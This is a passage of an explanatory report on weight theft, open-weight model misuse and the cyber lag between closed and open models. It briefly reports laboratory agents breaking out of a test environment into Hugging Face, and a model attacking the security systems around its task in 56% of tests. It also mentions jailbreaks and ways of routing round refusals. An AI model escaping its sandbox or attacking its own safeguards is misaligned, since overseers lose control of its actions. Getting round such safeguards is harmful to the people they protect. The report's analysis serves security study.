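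Where the company enforces the limit also matters, because an intruder who takes over the server holding the weights can change any limit set there. A limit enforced by a separate device on the outgoing connection is harder to defeat, and RAND includes hardware-enforced limits in SL4. Its experts had a "heated debate" about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

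Such limits don't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk, or protect copies that a partner keeps on its own computers. A thief can also shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, though this somewhat reduces the model's quality. The limits don't prevent distillation either, because it uses the model's ordinary replies. The model's design contains much less information than its weights, and RAND notes that an engineer could carry it out in their head. An intruder who can secretly run the model on the company's own servers may not need to move the weights at all, though the company could end that access once it found out.

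### Known leaks

The two best-known leaks of model weights came from people outside the company who already had them. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access, and by March copies were circulating online. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model, which reportedly performed nearly as well as GPT-4. RAND counts at least one of these cases, and arguably both, as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

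Neither leaker had to break into the developer's computers, so encryption and data limits there would not have helped. Both companies had shared the model file and relied on every recipient not to leak it. Developers that offer their strongest models only through an API have mostly prevented this kind of leak, unless they also let partners run the models on the partners' own machines.

Few cases have become public since. On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, asking for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, and for details of their defences. Alper noted in a Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that American companies had described many cases of distillation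 but few thefts of weights were known. The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately reply to Reuters.

Khanna warned that China could erase the American lead in AI by stealing an advanced model's weights, and that a hostile non-state group could use stolen weights to endanger all of humanity. These are a politician's warnings. His questions to the companies are more useful for gathering evidence, because only the companies know how often attackers have tried to steal their models.

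In a November 2026 report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also concentrates on routes other than stolen weights. It attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, and says American firms help supply training data. None of the report's five main findings is about stolen weights, although its classified annex might include more on them.

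The short public record is weak evidence that theft is rare. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of major state operations they knew about had never become public. Skilled intruders often go undetected for years, and a company that discovers a theft may prefer not to announce it. Hackers have taken secrets from companies with large security budgets, including source code from Microsoft. They could also have taken weights without the public finding out, but there is no public evidence that they have.

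### Break-outs by the laboratories' own agents

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an OpenAI test of hacking skills. According to Fortune (2026), they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Astra was not involved. Alper reports that Anthropic's agents also hacked into outside systems, and that Meta and Google say they have seen similar behaviour.

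None of these incidents was a theft of weights. When an agent works on a task, its commands usually run on a test machine, while the model's weights are on other servers, so a connection from the test machine to the internet does not necessarily give anyone access to the weights.

The incidents show that OpenAI, a leading laboratory, failed to keep a test environment separate from the internet. It paused some of its frontier training for two weeks afterwards to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. Companies use the same kinds of controls to keep model weights from leaving their systems. OpenAI discovered important weaknesses only after its agents had exploited them, so a laboratory's confidence in its internal security is limited evidence that the security works.

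Agents also complicate the problem of insiders, because a company may give an agent access to its code and internal systems, much as it would an employee. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the security systems around a difficult task instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, though OpenAI designed and ran the test itself. RAND's restrictions on copying weights were meant mainly for human insiders, but a laboratory could also apply them to agents.

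### How theft differs from an open release

Someone who steals a current frontier model avoids the lag behind the frontier, which was four to seven months in AISI's cyber tests. If the stolen model is still in development, the thief might get ahead of what is publicly available. The stolen copy could also have weaker safeguards, since laboratories use some internal tools that are less restricted than their products, as Anthropic acknowledges.

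Far fewer people have a stolen model than an openly released one, at least at first. An open release reaches everyone who wants the model, including people who want to cause a disaster and have no connection to a state or a criminal group. In the formula for added deaths, a secret theft should therefore add fewer attempts per year than an open release of the same model. How much harm a theft does depends mostly on what the thief wants.

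The thief usually has a reason to keep the copy secret, because its value depends partly on others not having it and discovery could bring arrest or retaliation. Secrecy limits how far the model spreads, but it also keeps defenders from learning about the theft. AISI and CAISI can download an open-weight model and measure what attackers could do with it. They may have tested the original of a stolen model, but they cannot examine a copy they don't know exists.

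Running a stolen model also takes more work than running an open one. A suitable server is relatively easy to rent, but the thief may have only the weights, without the instructions, software and hosts that come with an open release. RAND expects that an attacker might be able to work out a model's design from the structure of its weights, though this would still take capable engineers. Lawful hosts would have good reason to refuse a stolen model.

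This work is still small compared with training the model, which the thief avoids. RAND quotes estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the 2024 cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

Thieves may not be able to keep a stolen model secret, because others can steal it from them or one of them can publish it. Intelligence agencies have lost hacking tools in this way, and RAND's list of serious breaches includes leaks from the American NSA and CIA. In 2017, criminals and states reused a leaked NSA tool, including in the WannaCry attack, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. If a stolen model leaked like this, its developer would have no more control over it than over a model it had released openly.

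The consequences of a theft depend on who has the weights. Known cases are too few to learn from, so the following comparison is based on each holder's incentives.

| Holder | Reason to keep the copy secret | Ability to run and alter the model | Likely uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state | Strong, since disclosure would alert its rivals and could bring retaliation | High | Spying, military hacking, improving its own models |
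| A criminal group | Mixed, since it can earn money by using the model, selling it or threatening to publish it | Varies, and it may need to hire engineers | Fraud, extortion, attacks on companies |
| Anyone, after a public leak | None | Varies widely, but people soon share software and instructions | Everything people do with open-weight models |

A state could gain most by using the copy to improve its own models. It could generate as many replies as its computers allowed and train another model on them, without needing fraudulent accounts. It could also study the stolen model's internal workings, which API customers never see. But stealing the weights would not give the state the chips or researchers needed to build the next model, so a single theft would not put it permanently level with the original developer.

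Ordinary criminals have much less reason to steal weights. They can already download an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, and for many frauds a slightly better model would make little difference. A group that broke into a laboratory might find it more profitable to demand a ransom than to learn how to run the model. If the laboratory refused to pay, the group could publish the weights for anyone to use.

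### Does a short lag make theft unimportant?

If open-weight models match a closed model within months, a thief who steals its weights seems to gain only those months of early access. A laboratory could argue that expensive protection, which also slows its researchers, therefore adds little safety. This argument is reasonable for capabilities that are about as dangerous in one month as in the next, but much weaker for those that do most of their damage soon after they appear.

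Finding unknown flaws in software is a capability of the second kind. When a model first becomes able to find many of these flaws, no one has fixed them yet, so whoever searches first can find them. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at launch and planned to widen access for defenders next. A thief with the weights could start searching at the same time as the defenders, or earlier.

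Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software (the numbers here are invented). Defenders repair them at a steady rate over six months, and an open-weight model with the same ability appears after five months. A thief who has the weights from the first day can attack all 1,000 flaws, which stay open for three months on average. Attackers who wait for the open-weight model find about 167 flaws left, which stay open for another two weeks on average. If opportunity is the number of flaws multiplied by the average time they stay open, the thief has 36 times as much, although the theft brought the capability forward by only five months.

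Many organisations install updates late or never, so people who wait for the open-weight model would find more unfixed flaws than this example suggests. RAND cites automated scans in which about 40% of websites had known vulnerabilities or other security problems. The thief's advantage is greatest against targets that fix flaws promptly, which include many of those that matter most to a state.

The first months after a theft could also matter a great deal if the stolen model speeds up AI research. One of Anthropic's danger thresholds is a doubling of the usual pace of progress. If a state stole a model that met this threshold and had enough chips to use it fully, six months of research would produce a year's progress, and the improved models could help with the next round of research. With too few chips the state would gain less, which is one reason a theft need not eliminate the original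 developer's lead.

The argument about a short lag is stronger for biological weapons. Anthropic's consultations with biosecurity experts suggested that the work takes a long time and involves repeated problems. Defences such as vaccines also take time to prepare. A group planning a long project could lose relatively little by waiting a few months for an open-weight model. By then far more people would have the capability too, so the open release might add more risk than the theft.

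That assumes open-weight models will reach the same biological capability. If their developers successfully filter dangerous biology out of the training data, the models may stay behind in that subject even as they catch up in others. A closed model trained on the full data would remain valuable to a thief for much longer than the general lag between closed and open-weight models. The same would be true if the few companies that publish the strongest open-weight models stopped doing so.

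The argument also assumes that theft happens only once. An intruder who stays undetected in a laboratory's systems could steal each new model as it appears and so stay level with the frontier, however quickly open-weight models follow. A short lag between frontier and open-weight models makes a stolen copy lose its value sooner, but it also gives the thief more reason to steal the next one.

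## What misuse of downloadable models has been observed?

Few thefts of weights have become public, so almost everything known about the misuse of privately run copies concerns models whose developers published the weights. There is strong evidence that people have used these models to make images of child sexual abuse, and much weaker evidence that they have used them for hacking or terrorism. The most detailed cases of hacking and terrorism involve closed models, whose developers can see how the models are used on their own servers.

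### Images of child sexual abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source image models the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate child sexual abuse material. The foundation is a British charity legally permitted to view such material to get it removed. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. That total covers every kind of AI model, so it doesn't show how many came from downloaded ones.

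The finding about open models comes from what analysts see in offenders' forums. Members advise each other not to use cloud services because a company might keep records that identify them, and some forums ban people who try to use those services. In December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models on one dark web forum, including some trained to reproduce the likenesses of known victims. Some image files also record which model made them, but many don't.

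Downloadable models clearly make a difference here, for the same reasons that led Kapoor and colleagues to rate the added risk of non-consensual sexual images as considerable. Analysts can sometimes tell an image is artificial only because they know the victim and know the scene never happened. Offenders could make similar images with a poorly safeguarded closed service, but they say they avoid such services for fear of being traced.

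The Internet Watch Foundation found 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. This increase is an uncertain measure of growth because the count depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, as the foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains. The report also notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025. Offenders share many models and images over encrypted networks that the foundation cannot see, so the true amount of material is probably larger.

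### Criminal chatbots and malware

Security researchers have also found open-weight models in criminal tools, but there is little evidence that the models helped criminals much. In 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot for sale on a criminal forum. Its seller claimed to have built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. In 2025 Cato Networks, also a security company, examined two services that used the WormGPT name and extracted their hidden instructions. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The other passed its customers' requests to xAI's Grok, a closed model, with instructions meant to get round Grok's safeguards.

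These investigations show that people sold the services, but not how much harm the customers did or whether an ordinary chatbot would have worked just as well for them.

Malware that uses a model provides firmer evidence, because researchers can analyze the program itself. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware (malware that locks up a victim's files and demands payment). The program used a locally run copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to write the scripts it needed. ESET had found samples on a website where people upload suspicious files, but no sign that it had been used in an attack. PromptLock soon turned out to be a prototype built by researchers at New York University, so it is evidence that such malware is feasible but should not count as a case of misuse.

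In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported that attackers had emailed malware called LameHug to government officials. The team linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. The malware prompted an open-weight Qwen model hosted on Hugging Face to write commands for gathering information from the infected computer. A programmer could easily have written these commands in advance, so the model probably added little. Because the attackers used a hosted copy instead of running the model themselves, the host could cut off their access.

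According to CBS News, the security company Mindgard jailbroke Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 in a week and got it to produce material on terrorist plots, cyberattacks and biological weapons. This demonstration showed what a determined user could get the model to write, but it did not show that anyone had used the model this way or that the instructions would have worked.

### Terrorist use

The fullest account of terrorists using AI concerns the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members, who described using "major frontier systems" since 2023 to make bombs deadlier, operate captured weapons, study failed attacks and improve security. Ingram's *The Handler Was the App* describes what appears to be the same research, a Cambridge study by Antonia Juelich based on 57 interviews. In one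 story, a commander whose fighters kept dying in the trenches around army bases asked a chatbot how to get motorcycles across. The fighters practised jumping the trenches and later took a base.

These accounts describe real operations, so they are more informative than a test. But former members are recalling events from months or years earlier, and nobody has published the conversations. The interviews cannot show whether the raid would have failed without the chatbot, because the riders also had mechanics and a lot of practice. The phrase "major frontier systems" suggests that the group mostly used closed services, so the case provides little evidence about downloaded models.

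Terrorists may not need a downloaded model to avoid refusals. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable attack plans for its investigators.

*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, is more sceptical, arguing that many expected threats are hypothetical and come from worst-case speculation. Terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. This gives good reason to doubt that they will soon run a trillion-parameter model on rented servers, but less reason to doubt that they will use a small stripped model on a laptop, which has most of these qualities.

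### What Anthropic found on its own service

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work.

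Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the following December to August and reports that all kinds of attackers now work this way. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion network went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

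Anthropic could read the attackers' requests and see what Claude did in response, so it could judge the model's contribution far better than anyone could for WormGPT. Anthropic believes such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. But it can't rerun the attacks without Claude, and it chose the most notable cases rather than a typical sample.

The same report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons.

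| Research | What Claude did | How Anthropic's filters responded |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that could make the chikungunya virus more harmful | Edited later research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Helped plan studies, analyse data and write up results | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
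| Animal venoms, with painkillers as one aim | Helped build a collection of venom molecules and software to optimise them | Mostly did not block it |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the design work and progress reports | Mostly did not block it |

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. All the work could have medical uses, and Anthropic judged that Claude's help in the bird flu case was mainly clerical. The company sees the cases as evidence that research groups linked to states of concern routinely evade its controls, not that a biological attack is near.

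The chikungunya case is the most relevant to open weights. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. When Claude's filters began to block some of their requests, the platform's developer set the platform to send those requests to more permissive models. Anthropic doesn't name these models or say whether their weights were open, but a downloaded model would be an obvious alternative for customers whose requests the best-protected model refuses.

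### Why nobody can compare the totals

Developers receive no records of how their models are used on private machines, which distorts any count of known misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people misuse closed models 1,000 times in a year and private copies of open-weight models another 1,000 times. If closed developers detect one case in five and investigators learn of one private case in 200, the public record will contain 200 cases for closed models and 5 for open-weight ones. If private misuse were ten times as common, the record would contain 50 open-weight cases, still far fewer than the 200 for closed models. Estimating the totals from known cases requires both detection rates, and nobody has measured either.

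Misuse is easier to observe when it produces sexual abuse imagery, because offenders share the images and the images themselves are evidence. When a hacker gets help from a privately run model, only the code is left behind, and investigators can rarely tell from the code whether a model helped write it. They may find out if they seize the hacker's computer, or if the malware itself calls a model, as LameHug did.

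Developers of closed models also see only part of how their models are misused. The chikungunya platform sent some of its traffic through a service that kept no records of the content. Several of the hackers used API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so that their requests appeared to come from a legitimate business.

Anthropic's investigations have also incidentally found a few uses of models outside its control. A researcher whom Anthropic linked to Chinese military institutions was using Claude to write software for choosing air defence targets, and connected that software to a self-hosted model on an internal network. A group of Russian freelancers was building a drone swarm in which a small onboard language model would decide when to attack. Anthropic does not identify either model, but the freelancers probably adapted a published one, since a small team is unlikely to have trained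 a language model from scratch.

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, which let Anthropic see what those customers were doing. One customer, probably connected to the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single person's movements and believed the model was Moonshot's Kimi. Another was working with data from a Russian defence agency through DeepSeek. These customers used hosted services rather than downloaded models, and Anthropic accuses both companies, which are its competitors, of copying its models. But if its account is right, Anthropic learned of this use only because the companies forwarded the requests.

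### Little misuse, or little seen?

One reading of the thin record is that downloadable models have so far added little to hacking or terrorism. The known hacking tools were unimpressive, and the LameHug attackers used their model for a simple job despite having a state's resources. A mass-casualty attack would be hard to miss even if the model's role stayed hidden, and Homeland Security Newswire acknowledges that the known terrorist uses have not reached that scale.

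The other reading is that the misuse exists but nobody sees it. War on the Rocks (2026) predicts that freely available open-weight models will drive many of the risks from violent groups, short of threats to humanity's survival. The behaviour of sexual offenders gives this prediction some support, because those who feared being traced did move to models they could run privately.

Criminals may also have preferred closed models because they were better. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, none of which worked. Stolen keys let criminals use closed models cheaply, because the victim pays for the computing. The victim also takes the initial blame. The bird flu researcher kept using Anthropic's weakest models for weeks, although open-weight models of similar ability were probably available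 by then, so familiarity and convenience may matter as much as capability. However, Anthropic's cases include only people who chose Claude, so people who preferred a private model, or used one alongside Claude, would mostly be missing.

If the recorded cases reflect attackers' preference for closed services, they are a poor guide to the future, because attackers would have more reason to switch to open-weight models as those models improve and closed services block more of what attackers want. For hacking, the evidence is about equally consistent with a small amount of private misuse and a fairly large amount of low-level misuse. It does not support the claim that open-weight models have already caused a catastrophe.

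### The Belfer Center's predictions

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, Harvard Belfer Center, 2026) ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists using AI. In a pre-mortem, people assume that something has gone wrong and try to work out what led to it.

Stephen Casper, who also led the survey of open problems in open-weight safety, explained the group's view of open weights in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). He expects the attackers in a major event (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage) to use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. He reasons that closed developers can combine several kinds of safeguard, while open-weight developers have far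 fewer reliable ones.

Evidence from the attackers' computers that they had relied on an open-weight model would support this prediction, as would records showing that they had used a closed service without the usual protections. An attack planned through a closed service with all those protections working would count against it.

The prediction is harder to prove wrong than it sounds, because it covers every open-weight model and any poorly safeguarded closed model, without defining "poorly safeguarded". After a serious attack, almost any closed model involved would seem to fit that description. If the Government Accountability Office's results mean that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all fit it, hardly any model could prove the prediction wrong. A fair test would need a list, written before the attack, of the protections a closed model must have. Even then, one attack that matched the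 prediction would not show that open-weight models were the greater danger, because the prediction does not specify which of the two kinds is more likely to be involved.

Investigators would also have to establish that the model made a difference to the attack. Casper mentions an attack in India in which, he says, people consulted models about making substances such as ricin. It is much easier to prove that someone consulted a model than that they depended on it. If the attackers had run a model privately and then destroyed the computer, investigators might never learn that they had used one.

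Casper thinks a major event will happen eventually and that there are credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". A year without such an event could not disprove either claim. His forecast about capability is more specific. Because open-weight models have reliably stayed about six months behind, he thinks one might match the cyber skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. Government evaluators could check this by running the same cyber tests on the new model.

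## How large is the cyber risk, and how much time does the lag give defenders?

Several tests from the second half of 2026 bear on Casper's forecast that an open-weight model might match the hacking skills of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas. UK AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3, released in July and updated in August, is a good place to start because neither institute sells models or security products.

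On ExploitBench's 41 exploit-writing tasks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GLM-5.2 had scored 21% in CAISI's earlier report, so a difference of a few points means little. The scores also include credit for partial progress, such as crashing the program. The hardest milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run commands of their choosing on the target. Kimi K3 didn't reach it on any task, while the strongest closed models reached it on an average of 20. For an attacker who needs a finished exploit, the gap between Kimi K3 and those closed models would therefore be larger than the overall scores suggest.

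Kimi K3 did better on "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already finished the attack, and the two most reliable did so in six and seven of ten attempts.

The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody has given it a way in. But nobody defends the test range or responds to alarms, and its builders deliberately included a route that works. Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate well, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate below 1% or above 40%. If the true rate were 10%, an attacker who tried 20 similar networks would have an 88% chance of taking over at least one. Those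 odds might be good enough for a criminal with no particular victim in mind, but not for a spy who needs to get into one specific network unnoticed.

### Tests of newer models

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August after a two-week delay. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted the time to strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. That difference could easily be chance unless Anthropic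 made a couple of thousand attempts with each model.

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, found a wider gap on longer tasks. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests.

Irregular had earlier run its own copy of Kimi K3, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved several short technical tasks and became the first open-weight model to solve a challenge on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. No publicly evaluated model of any kind had solved one by the end of 2025. Kimi K3 solved nothing on FrontierCyber, where a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in real systems without being told where to look. GLM-5.2 had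 solved nothing on either suite, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

In November 2026, Wired reported a much smaller gap in a test by the evaluation company Vals. Vals built two simulated corporate networks. In one, the model had to break in through a public website, and in the other, it had to break into one company's network and use that to reach another's. A version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol available only to trusted partners through OpenAI's Daybreak programme completed 81% of the goals on average, and a DeepSeek model completed 73%, according to K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026).

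DeepSeek fell further behind on the harder network. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the OpenAI model completed 27 of the 31 goals (87%) and DeepSeek completed 21 (68%). If the overall figures are simple averages of the two scenarios, DeepSeek was slightly ahead on the easier one, with about 78% to the OpenAI model's 75%. Two networks are a small sample. Other models' scores varied widely, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 63%, Kimi K3 at 38% and GLM-5.3 Flash at 20%.

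Two security companies have published results that are even more favourable to open weights. Infosecurity Magazine describes a test that the Israeli company A Security released on 23 November. A Security generated new web applications, each with 14 planted flaws and realistic defences such as firewalls and request limits. It then ran each model within its own attack software and gave it 100 leads to investigate. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash both found 86%, and the other closed models did no better.

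No model could have trained on these applications, which is a strength of the design. But 93% and 86% differ by only one flaw in 14, and each model had three runs. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the test included no Claude model. A Security also supplied the leads, so the models had less searching to do than a real attacker would. DeepSeek cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw and the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85, though these figures leave out the cost of finding the leads.

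In another vendor's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took control of all 11 vulnerable targets for a total of $4.65 and, as expected, failed on four targets without the flaws. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model* (Tsarimi, 2026) reports that a check of the logs found five of the 11 attacks had used routes the testers had not planned. The model was resourceful, but some of the targets were also easier to attack than their designers intended.

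Some tests no longer separate the models clearly. On CyberBench, another benchmark from Vals AI, Kimi K3 scores 75%, less than three points behind GPT-6 Sol. But on Vals AI's simulated networks, Kimi K3 completed less than half as many goals as the restricted version of GPT-6 Sol. Someone who saw only the CyberBench result would conclude that the lag had almost gone.

### The preparation window

The preparation window is the time defenders have between a capability appearing in a closed model and the same capability appearing in freely available weights. For Claude Mythos Preview's capabilities, the window opened on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model and gave a small group of companies access. An open-weight model with equal capabilities would arrive on 7 August 2026 if the lag is four months, on 7 November if it is seven, and on 7 April 2027 if it is twelve.

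The test results differ by type of work. For writing exploits, four months was slightly too short for open-weight models to catch up. Kimi K3's weights came out a little under four months after Mythos Preview was announced, and it scored 32% on ExploitBench, far below Mythos Preview's 57%. GLM-5.3's weights followed about a month later. If Anthropic's figures of 12% and 14% are representative, open-weight models had nearly caught up at this skill within five months. NIST's estimate of a four-month lag is broadly consistent with this.

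The window for attacks on whole networks probably lasted longer. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones". *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that it did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Kimi K3 was less than four months behind as measured by the first complete attack, but it averaged 17 steps, only one more than Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The Vals result makes it plausible that DeepSeek had made up most of the difference by November, seven months after the announcement. Running DeepSeek's model on "The Last Ones" would be a better check, since Vals used different networks and compared the model with a different closed one.

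None of these tests shows that the lag has ended for finding unknown flaws in real software. The most relevant evidence is Kimi K3's failure on FrontierCyber, which dates from the summer. The lag for this task could still be twelve months. This matters a lot because most companies with early access to Mythos Preview use it to find such flaws.

The window protects only against attacks that need a model this good. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher quoted in Willison (2026), believes that an open-weight model from 2025 with good attack software around it could break into most networks. Researchers at the security company XBOW warned CyberScoop that cheaper, mid-range models may be the greater long-term threat. If they are right, organisations with poor security have no window left, and the dates above matter mainly for well-defended ones.

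The next window might be longer because some Chinese developers have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive abilities of their recent models, and that Alibaba has withheld the weights of its latest flagship. It isn't clear how much the reductions achieve. Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the models with reduced abilities, still scored 63% in the Vals test, well above the older Kimi K3.

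### What defenders did with early access

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to help defenders use the lag. Its launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco. They could use Mythos Preview only for defensive work on their own and open-source software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

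OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, with different levels of access. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber, available at the Red level, did better than the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws in open-source software and judging how serious they were.

Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, provides the best outside evidence on whether early access helped. He compared 13 large firms in Glasswing with 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. After the launch, the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to the Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 a month per firm. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Relative to 26 large firms outside China, the increase was about 40%, according to a summary of the paper that Mediafax reproduces.

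Independent researchers who sell the flaws they find had no access to the model. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in that software and about two and a half times as many in other software. Early access may therefore have indirectly helped some firms outside the programme.

Mosk also found that the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, from 1.4% before the launch. The number of exploited flaws did not change, and extra disclosures alone could explain most of a fall this size. For example, if firms disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14, the share is 1.4%. If the firms then disclose 2,200 and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to 0.6%.

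The study does show that publishing many more flaws caused no visible rise in exploitation, though it was reasonable to fear one. Mosk thinks defenders were also finding flaws before attackers could, because the probability that attackers were already using a flaw when it became public fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms. His explanation is plausible, but a larger total number of flaws would also lower that probability. The firms were also far from a random sample, since Anthropic picked companies with large security teams and widely used products.

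### Finding is faster than fixing

Open-source software has fared worse. Anthropic itself scans widely used open-source projects and reports the flaws it finds to their maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that, as of 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of 97 fixes. By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 fixes (Anthropic, 2026).

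Over five months, the share of flaws reported by Anthropic that had a known fix doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Anthropic reported roughly 21 flaws a day in that period, while maintainers fixed about three. The actual number of unfixed flaws is probably somewhat smaller, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

Most of the delay comes from the time people need to confirm each finding, write a report, design a fix and check that it doesn't break anything. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. In three weeks, business customers using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws with a model that was already on general sale.

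Outsiders have questioned how useful the findings are. Writing for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The ledger listed 202 fixes, but Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Garrity still considers AI tools very valuable for finding flaws. Schneier (2026) is harsher in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denying that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objecting that Anthropic asks people to trust results without publishing the details.

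The government tests don't fully settle Schneier's objection. They show that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits and attacking networks, but ExploitBench gives models the flaw to exploit, so it doesn't test which model is best at finding flaws. If other models find flaws nearly as well, early access gave defenders less of an advantage than Anthropic claims, and attackers may have less to gain from the next open release.

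### How long protection takes to reach users

A fix protects users only once they install it. By convention, a researcher publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available if that comes sooner. The 45 days give users time to update. Anthropic reports that fixes for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average.

These figures can be used to calculate the latest date on which a defender could report a flaw and still have users protected before an open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview arrived. The table compares the average fix, which takes two weeks, with a slow one that takes the full 90 days. In both cases, users are assumed to take 45 days to install the fix.

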